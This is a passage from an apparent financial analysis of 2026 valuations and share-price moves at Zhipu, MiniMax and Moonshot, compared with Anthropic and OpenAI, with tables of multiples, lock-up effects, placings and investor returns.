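Bloomberg's ratio of 600 for Zhipu is based on past revenue. At its May valuation, Anthropic was worth about 210 times its 2025 revenue. On that measure, Zhipu was about three times as expensive as Anthropic, and MiniMax twice as expensive. An investor told Gu and colleagues that Anthropic was worth 20 to 30 times ARR, but comparing that multiple with Bloomberg's 600 would make Zhipu look 20 to 30 times as expensive because the two ratios use different measures of revenue.

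### Reasons for a higher multiple

Small companies can grow by large percentages more easily than big ones. MiniMax could double its sales by adding $150 million of ARR, while OpenAI needed another $24 billion. That justifies some premium for the Chinese companies, as it did for Anthropic in 2024.

Actual growth is a weaker argument for Zhipu's and MiniMax's valuations. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, while theirs grew less than threefold. Zhipu's API business was growing much faster than the rest of the company, with ARR up 60-fold in the year to March, so its investors had some reason to give less weight to the annual figure, though MiniMax's investors had less reason to do so. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times its level a year earlier. Zhipu's was five times its year-earlier level, and MiniMax's was almost four times.

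The Chinese companies compare more favorably with OpenAI than with Anthropic, because OpenAI's growth in 2025 was closer to theirs. But OpenAI had told investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, according to Fortune. Its $840 billion valuation was three times that forecast, and meeting the forecast would require sales to grow about 12-fold from their March level. For MiniMax's March value to equal three times its 2030 revenue, it would need nearly $14 billion of revenue that year, more than 90 times its February ARR.

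Scarcity better explains Zhipu's and MiniMax's multiples. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS, told Gu and colleagues that very few model developers were listed anywhere in the world, and that the limited number of tradable shares had also raised prices.

Wang Lixing, chief executive of the investment bank China Renaissance, gave three more reasons for the high Chinese valuations: China's wish to replace foreign models with its own, the rapid growth in token use, and the use of Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices to value private companies. Demand for Chinese models could bring in revenue, especially as Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. But the third reason explains only how high valuations spread to Moonshot, not why Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices were high.

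Yu and Vishnoi also mention state support and cheaper electricity, which lowers the cost of running models. Both could help the companies survive, but neither had produced high profit margins by the middle of 2026.

### Reasons for a lower multiple

Chinese companies earn much less per token. The investor who spoke to Gu and colleagues estimated that Chinese and foreign token prices can differ by a factor of more than ten or even twenty. Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter, but at a tenth of the price, a company must process ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. Some of that use was also free or discounted, and customers may leave when they have to pay full price.

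Anthropic was also closer to making a profit than Zhipu or MiniMax. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $8.06 billion, or about $1.75 for each dollar of revenue. Zhipu's adjusted loss was $4.40 per dollar of revenue, and MiniMax's was $3.20. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss fell to $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar, while Zhipu and MiniMax were still losing at least $2 per dollar of revenue. Few investors could have seen Anthropic's accounts in March, but the difference makes the Chinese companies' premium harder to defend now.

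Anthropic's reported net loss for the half-year was far larger, at $80.7 billion. Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of it to the rising value of notes that could convert into shares. MiniMax's reported loss for 2025 was inflated in much the same way.

Politics can reduce sales and the number of possible investors. US export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Beijing has restricted American investment in its leading AI firms, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants a $30bn valuation six months after being worth $4bn* (2026). Wang Jie, an investor in Moonshot, told Gu and colleagues that Anthropic's distillation accusation had somewhat reduced confidence in MiniMax.

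The American companies also carry a large risk. Dina reports that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade and must pay about 80% of it even if it needs less. If demand for AI falls, Anthropic could owe far more than it earns. Zhipu and MiniMax have much smaller commitments, partly because they cannot buy as many advanced chips.

These disadvantages should have made Zhipu and MiniMax cheaper than Anthropic per dollar of sales, although their small size and Zhipu's fast-growing API business were reasons for a higher price. But relative to ARR, Zhipu and MiniMax were four and ten times as expensive as Anthropic. Scarcity and expectations of much faster growth most likely explain such a large gap, and only growth could have justified it over the long term.

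### The American companies in December 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, above its proposed range of $70–78, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly taking Anthropic's value above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

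OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not list in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.5 trillion, according to Talk Fuse's *OpenAI secures $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that sources described the round as a bridge to a later listing.

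The table annualises third-quarter revenue, using figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's value is based on its share price of just over $110 on December 1.

| | Listing status | Value | Annualised third-quarter revenue | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq | About $2 trillion | $68 billion | 29 |
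| OpenAI | Private | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |

OpenAI's multiple falls to 25 if it is based on annualised revenue at the end of November, which EconoTimes puts at about $50 billion, but that revenue had not grown for two months. Anthropic's growth also slowed. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, after more than doubling the quarter before.

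Anthropic's share price has also been volatile. It rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, around the time the company joined a major stock index. Like Zhipu and MiniMax, Anthropic sold only a small part of itself, about 6%, in its public offering. But those shares were worth $93.5 billion at the offer price, around 200 times the value of Zhipu's free float in early February, so many more investors could trade them.

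Anthropic's listing weakens one argument for paying a premium for Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong, which was that few other model developers had shares investors could buy. The investor who spoke to Gu and colleagues also thought that if Anthropic makes substantial profits in 2027 or 2028, investors may start valuing its rivals by their earnings instead of their sales. That would be difficult for Zhipu and MiniMax, which have no earnings. MiniMax had already lost its premium by October, when it was worth about 10 times its annualised August revenue, a much lower multiple than either American company's.

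## Did the March 2026 prices hold?

Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices did not hold, but Moonshot's valuation kept rising. Zhipu's shares almost quadrupled between mid-March and June 22, but by November 27 they were 44% below their March price. MiniMax's shares had lost about 85% by December 4. Moonshot had sought a valuation of $18 billion in March, and by the autumn investors valued it at about $50 billion.

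### Prices from March to December

Prices in the table are closing prices unless marked otherwise. The market values include the new shares that both companies issued in July and the additional shares that Zhipu issued in September.

| 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot's reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 | HK$622 ($35.5 billion) | HK$1,033 ($41.5 billion) | $18 billion (sought) |
| May 14 | About HK$1,116 ($64 billion) | About HK$825 ($33 billion) | $20 billion (agreed in early May) |
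| May 29 | HK$1,993 at the day's high ($114 billion) | HK$841 ($34 billion) | – |
| June 12 | HK$1,097 ($63 billion) | HK$396 ($16 billion) | $30 billion (sought) |
| June 22 | HK$2,410 ($138 billion) | – | – |
| July 7 | HK$1,610 ($92 billion) | – | More than $30 billion (mid-July) |
| August 6 | – | HK$311.60 at the day's high ($14 billion) | $50 billion (sought) |
| September 11 | HK$793 ($47 billion) | – | $50 billion (round under way) |
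| November 25 | – | HK$87.40 ($3.9 billion) | – |
| November 27 | HK$350.40 ($22 billion) | HK$111.20 ($5.0 billion) | About $50 billion (October) |
| December 4 | – | About HK$153 ($6.8 billion) | – |

The November 27 prices are from the last minutes of trading (每日经济新闻, *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%*, 2026). MiniMax's December 4 price of about HK$153 is an estimate. The shares reached a high of HK$193 that day (陳, *MiniMax股價飆四倍 M4模型登場*, 2026) and were up 48% in the morning (每日经济新闻, *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%*, 2026), so the previous close was about HK$130. They finished just over 17% above that (东方财富网, *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*, 2026). The headline of 陳's article mistakenly describes the rise as fourfold.

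A share split would lower the price of each share without reducing the value of shareholders' holdings, so the comparison with March works only if Zhipu did not split its shares. Zhipu had about 446 million shares in March. It sold 19.78 million more in July, or 4.25% of the new total, according to 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). That implies a total of 465 million, which matches the old total plus the new shares. Figures in 智通财经's *智谱(02513)拟配售最多2196.5万股新H股及发行本金总额为201.4亿元的可换股债券* (2026) imply the same total just before Zhipu's next sale in September, so there had been no split by then, and there is no sign of one later. Zhipu's market capitalisation fell 38% between March 17 and November 27, slightly less than its share price, because of the new shares.

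### Zhipu's peak in June

Both companies' shares fell by about half in the two weeks to June 12, while the Hang Seng Tech Index lost only 8.4% over a month. Caixin linked the fall to the approaching end of the lock-ups. It also mentioned a global pullback in technology shares and a broker's view that investors were moving money into very large new listings. SpaceX, one such listing, went public on June 12.

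MiniMax fell 53% from its May 29 close, and Zhipu fell 45% from its high that day. The falls were similar even though lock-ups were due to end on 65% of MiniMax's shares and only 6% of Zhipu's. This suggests that the main cause was not fear of the lock-ups ending but something that affected both companies, such as investors becoming less willing to hold expensive AI shares.

The two companies' share prices then diverged. On June 15, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48%, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. A week later they rose by as much as 42%, to HK$2,980, before closing at HK$2,410, according to Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026). The closing price was about 1,970% above the January offer price; the figure of about 2,400% that Caixin gives for the close was the gain at the day's high. Between the high and the close, Zhipu's market capitalisation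 fell by about $33 billion, nearly as much as the company had been worth in mid-March.

Reporters gave two reasons for the rally. Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, linked it to Zhipu's new model, which ranked second in the world on Code Arena's list for front-end web development, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, also pointed to Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, which left a gap that Zhipu could fill. (Code Arena had already ranked Fable 5 in June, so the July 1 date that Randy Xia gave for it may have been that of its return.)

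The new model better explains the rally. Anthropic does not sell Claude in mainland China, so customers looking for a replacement would mostly have been abroad, where MiniMax earned a larger share of its revenue than Zhipu did. Yet MiniMax's shares did not rally, and in July it sold new ones at HK$268, about a third below their June 12 price. Investors were buying Zhipu in particular, and its small free float magnified the effect on its share price.

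### The lock-ups of July 8 and 9

Zhipu's cornerstone investors could sell from July 8, and MiniMax's shareholders from July 9. The two dates come close to a natural experiment because the companies were in the same business, had listed a day apart and faced the same market, but one released far more shares than the other.

Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026) valued Zhipu's unlocked shares at HK$41.3 billion, based on the July 7 close of HK$1,610. That is about 25.7 million shares, enough to increase the free float about two and a half times, from 17 million to 43 million. At MiniMax, HSBC's estimate of 65% equals about 204 million shares, which would have increased the free float thirteenfold, from 17 million to about 221 million.

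A larger float should have lowered both prices, and MiniMax's by more. MiniMax's shares fell about 18%, but Zhipu's rose 13%.

Most of Zhipu's cornerstone investors had pledged to keep their holdings, so few of the 25.7 million shares were likely to reach the market on July 8. This helps explain Zhipu's rise. When the feared increase in the float did not arrive, investors who had waited for the date to pass could buy, and short sellers who had expected a wave of selling had a reason to close their positions.

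MiniMax is a better test of the theory, and its shares did fall, as the theory predicts. The 18% drop was much larger than the average fall of about 4% that Ofek and Richardson found for American internet shares in the last week of their lock-ups. But it was small for a thirteenfold increase in the float. In the simulation by Hong and colleagues, tripling the float halved the price.

Investors had known the date since January, so part of the adjustment had probably come earlier. But short selling was so expensive that many people who expected a fall could not profit from it until more shares became available, which may be why the price still moved when the date arrived.

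The comparison is also weak because it covers only two companies and because different kinds of shareholders were free to sell at each. Zhipu's release consisted of shares that cornerstone investors had bought at the January offer price, while MiniMax's also included shares that private investors had bought for HK$118 or less. However, the size of shareholders' profits cannot explain the difference. At HK$1,610, Zhipu's cornerstone investors held shares worth almost 14 times what they had paid, so they had at least as much reason to sell as most of MiniMax's backers.

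The later falls are harder to explain by how much of each company was available to trade. From July 7 to November 27, Zhipu's shares fell 78%, although at most about 17% of the company was free to trade even after two sales of new shares. MiniMax's shares fell 59% from their July sale price over a similar period, with more than 70% of the company tradable. If scarcity had been supporting Zhipu's price, it stopped doing so while the shares were still fairly scarce.

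New buyers did not stop MiniMax's fall either. Mainland investors, who could buy its shares through Stock Connect from August, bought HK$596 million more than they sold in the three sessions to November 18. The shares still fell 20.5%, according to a notice carried beside 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*. At around HK$120 a share, the purchases would have been about 5 million shares. That was almost 30% of MiniMax's free float in March but about 2% in November, so the same demand had far less effect on the price.

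### The share sales

Once the lock-ups ended, both companies sold new shares to institutions, which is called a placing in Hong Kong. Zhipu's July placing raised HK$31.41 billion ($4 billion), according to its law firm, Linklaters (2026). The shares sold for HK$1,588 each, slightly below the July 7 close. Zhipu sold about half as many shares as in its January listing but raised seven times as much money.

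Zhipu's shares rose when it announced its placing, although shareholders often sell on such news because their stakes will shrink and the new shares usually come at a discount. *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reported the same reaction at Iluvatar CoreX, a chipmaker seeking HK$7.1 billion on the same day. Investors evidently still wanted more shares in Chinese AI companies after the lock-up releases.

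By September investors were less keen. Zhipu announced that it would sell 21.965 million shares at HK$714, about 10% below the previous close, and borrow 20.14 billion yuan ($3 billion) through convertible bonds. Yicai Global's *Z.AI's Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026) reported that the shares fell by as much as 10.5% the next trading day. That took them to about HK$710, just under the price of the new shares. The fundraising was also larger relative to the company's size, at about 11% of its market capitalisation, compared with about 4% in July.

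The September sale followed a sharp fall in Zhipu's share price. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gave the company's market capitalisation as $66 billion on September 3, or about HK$1,106 a share. By September 11 the price was HK$793. Between those dates, three US security agencies named Zhipu in their advisory on distillation. Dina (2026), in *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*, noted that the company raised the money soon after the advisory. The timing makes the advisory a plausible cause of the fall, but the $66 billion figure may have been some days old, so the fall may have begun earlier. The half-year loss that Zhipu published on August 31 may also have contributed.

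The bonds pay no interest and come due in 2027. Buyers paid 100.5% of face value, according to 证券时报's *智谱，约50亿美元融资落定* (2026), so they will lose a little money if Zhipu repays them in cash. In return, they can exchange the bonds for shares at HK$892.50. From the November 27 price, the shares would have to rise about two and a half times before the exchange paid off. If the shares don't rise that far, Zhipu will owe about $3 billion in cash.

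第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) confirmed that Zhipu had completed both sales by September 18. The rise in its share price up to March had brought the company almost no money, but between July and September Zhipu used its high share price to raise about $9 billion. Of this, $6 billion came from shares and never has to be repaid, and that amount was more than a quarter of Zhipu's market capitalisation in late November. Even if the investors who bought the new shares paid far too much, the sales left Zhipu with much more to spend on chips and research.

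### Rivals' models and DeepSeek's funding

Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares fell after DeepSeek released V4 in April. Zhipu's fall was brief, but MiniMax's may have lasted longer. By May 14, Zhipu's shares were up about 40% from April 12, before the release, and MiniMax's were down about 12%. MiniMax had won customers mainly through low prices, so a cheaper rival was a greater threat to it. Competition from Tencent's new flagship model may also have contributed.

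DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in June, and by September it was worth about $74 billion, according to China Money Network. This gave investors another Chinese model developer to value, although the public couldn't buy its shares. Any effect of the funding on Zhipu's shares can't be distinguished from their other movements in June, when they nearly halved and then more than doubled. Zhipu was worth almost twice DeepSeek's September valuation at the close on June 22, but less than a third of it by late November.

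Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to have had a larger effect. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the world's largest open-weight model, and demand soon strained Moonshot's computing capacity. Zhipu's shares fell 28% on July 17, two days after K3's release.

The timing is consistent with K3 having caused the fall but doesn't prove it. On July 15 itself, Zhipu's shares rose about 8% and MiniMax's 13%, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. Investors may have needed a day or two to try the model and read the test results. Zhipu had also issued its new shares on July 13, and its price was still more than double its mid-March level, so even less serious bad news could have prompted heavy selling.

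Moonshot's valuation, by contrast, rose. On July 19, *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a funding round that valued the company at more than $30 billion. Three days later, *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Moonshot would seek a valuation of $50 billion, before any new money, in talks starting in August. In January and February, good news for one of the three companies had tended to raise the value of all of them, but in July investors seem to have treated Moonshot's success as bad news for Zhipu.

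### MiniMax's fall and the M4 rebound

证券时报 says MiniMax's rapid decline began on June 1, when the company released its M3 model. It lists several later causes: the end of the lock-up, wider losses, stronger competition and a shortage of computing power. All of these happened, but listing them doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall. Most of the drop came before the lock-up ended. MiniMax's shares lost HK$880 between March 17 and December 4, about HK$637 of it by June 12.

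The shares fell 13.8% on November 25 to HK$87.40, their lowest close. Two days later MiniMax's and Zhipu's shares both rose by almost a fifth. 证券时报 describes a wider recovery in technology shares at the end of November, which would explain why the two moved together.

On the evening of December 3, MiniMax released M4. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3, and uses 66 billion of them for each token. The release date makes investors' reaction to the model unusually easy to see, although some acted before the release. MiniMax's shares had already risen 19% during trading that day, after social media posts set off speculation about a new model, according to headlines listed with 信報's *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片*.

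MiniMax's 48% gain the next morning shrank to 27% by midday and 17% by the close. Zhipu rose about 20% early on, briefly fell below its previous close and finished just over 2% higher. Investors apparently bought both stocks at first, then decided that M4 was good news mainly for MiniMax. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 1.4% that day, so the general market does not explain MiniMax's gain.

More than HK$14 billion of MiniMax shares changed hands on December 4. At an average price of HK$170, that would be about 82 million shares, nearly five times the company's free float in March. The price still swung by tens of percentage points in a day, so a tiny float was not necessary for such swings, and investors' uncertainty about the company's value was enough to cause them.

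财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reported concern that Chinese developers were running short of computing power. MiniMax addressed this by preparing M4 to run on chips from Huawei and from Alibaba's chip business. It did not train M4 on these chips, as 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) noted, so it still depends on other chips to develop its next model.

The saving comes mostly from using less fast memory. While a language model writes, it stores a record of the text so far, called a KV cache, and uses it to produce each new token. Long texts need a large cache, which normally sits in the chip's fastest and scarcest memory. M4 needs about a quarter as much cache per token as its predecessor. It also keeps most of the cache on ordinary solid-state drives and leaves only an index and frequently used parts in the fast memory, so one chip can serve more customers at once.

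证券时报 cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which M4 on a Huawei chip produced three times as much text per second as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on an Nvidia GB300. The GB300 has about twice the Huawei chip's memory and almost eight times its computing power. Because the test changed both the model and the chip, it is evidence of M4's efficiency but weak evidence of how the two chips compare.

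MiniMax also charges much more for M4 than it did for M2.5. Foreign customers pay $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, compared with $0.15 and $1.20 for the standard M2.5 in February. M4's prices are close to what Moonshot charged for K2.5. If customers accept them, MiniMax's low gross margin could improve, but one day of trading doesn't show that they will.

### Sales grew while prices fell

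Both companies' share prices fell despite rising sales. 证券时报 reported in September that Zhipu's API business had an ARR of $250 million in March, $1.0 billion in early July and $1.6 billion at the end of August. By then customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, and the average API price had roughly doubled. Sacra estimates that MiniMax's annualised revenue rose from about $150 million in February to $800 million in August.

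The table compares these sales with the latest market values. Zhipu's figures again include $78 million for on-premises work.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in annualised sales, February or March to August | 5.1 times | 5.3 times |
| Value ÷ annualised sales in mid-March | 108 | 277 |
| Latest value ÷ annualised August sales | 13 | 9 |
| Change in market value since March 17 | −38% | −84% |

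Sales grew by almost the same factor at both companies, so growth cannot explain why MiniMax did so much worse. Most of the difference comes from their starting multiples. In March, investors were paying more than twice as much for a dollar of MiniMax's sales as for a dollar of Zhipu's. By December, MiniMax's multiple had fallen below Zhipu's, but even at Zhipu's multiple of 13, MiniMax would be worth about $10 billion, 75% less than in March.

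The latest multiples are probably a little too high, because they divide November and December values by August sales. At the March multiples, Zhipu would now be worth about $180 billion and MiniMax more than $220 billion. Investors who bought in March correctly expected very fast growth but paid too much for it.

### Moonshot's private price

Moonshot's reported valuation rose from $30 billion to $35 billion over the summer and then to about $50 billion. China Money Network described the $50 billion round as still under way in early September. By October, a recent round had valued the company at about that amount, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026).

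A $50 billion valuation was 167 times Moonshot's June ARR of $300 million. Sales have probably grown since then because of K3. But to be worth $50 billion at Zhipu's latest multiple, Moonshot would need an ARR of about $3.8 billion, almost 13 times June's.

By late November, Moonshot's $50 billion valuation was almost four times the average market capitalisation of its two listed rivals. At the start of the year, its valuation had been about a third of their average. Either investors now thought Moonshot was far ahead of both, or its valuation was out of date, since much of the fall in its rivals' Hong Kong share prices came after September.

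A listing would settle the question. Moonshot filed a confidential application with the Hong Kong exchange at the start of September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). It first had to move its legal home from abroad to mainland China. It hopes to raise about $3 billion. It is also discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would offer Kimi to their cloud customers. Euronews, in *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026), and Kitson expect the listing in early 2027.

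If Moonshot raised $3 billion at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, it would sell less than 6% of the company, an even smaller stake than Zhipu sold in January. With so few shares for sale, a high price on the first day of trading would be weak evidence that the $50 billion valuation was right.

### Who gained and who lost

The table shows how investors who kept their shares had done as of the latest prices, from November 27 for Zhipu and December 4 for MiniMax.

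| Bought | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| In the January offering | +202% | −7% |
| At the first day's close | +166% | −56% |
| On March 6 | −34% | −81% |
| On March 17 | −44% | −85% |
| On March 18 | −53% | −88% |
| In the July placing | −78% | −43% |
| In the September placing | −51% | – |

Zhipu's March buyers had plenty of chances to sell at a profit. Someone who bought on March 17 and sold at the close on June 22 almost quadrupled their money, and someone who held on was still ahead in mid-September. The price may have moved in the first days of December, but a March 17 buyer would have broken even only if it had risen 78% in a week. MiniMax's March buyers had much less time to sell at a profit, since the shares never again reached their March 18 peak of HK$1,330.

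For Moonshot, the nearest equivalent to a March buyer is an investor in the May round, which valued the company before the new investment at $18 billion, the valuation it had asked for in March. At a $50 billion valuation, those investors' shares would be worth up to two and a half times what they paid, depending on how many new shares Moonshot issued in between. They have not been able to sell at that price on a public market.

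MiniMax's earlier private investors had a worse year than one would expect from the company's sales. On November 25, the shares closed at about $11.20, less than private investors had paid in December 2024, a month before the DeepSeek shock. By December 4, investors who had paid $15.14 a share in August 2025 were about 29% ahead.
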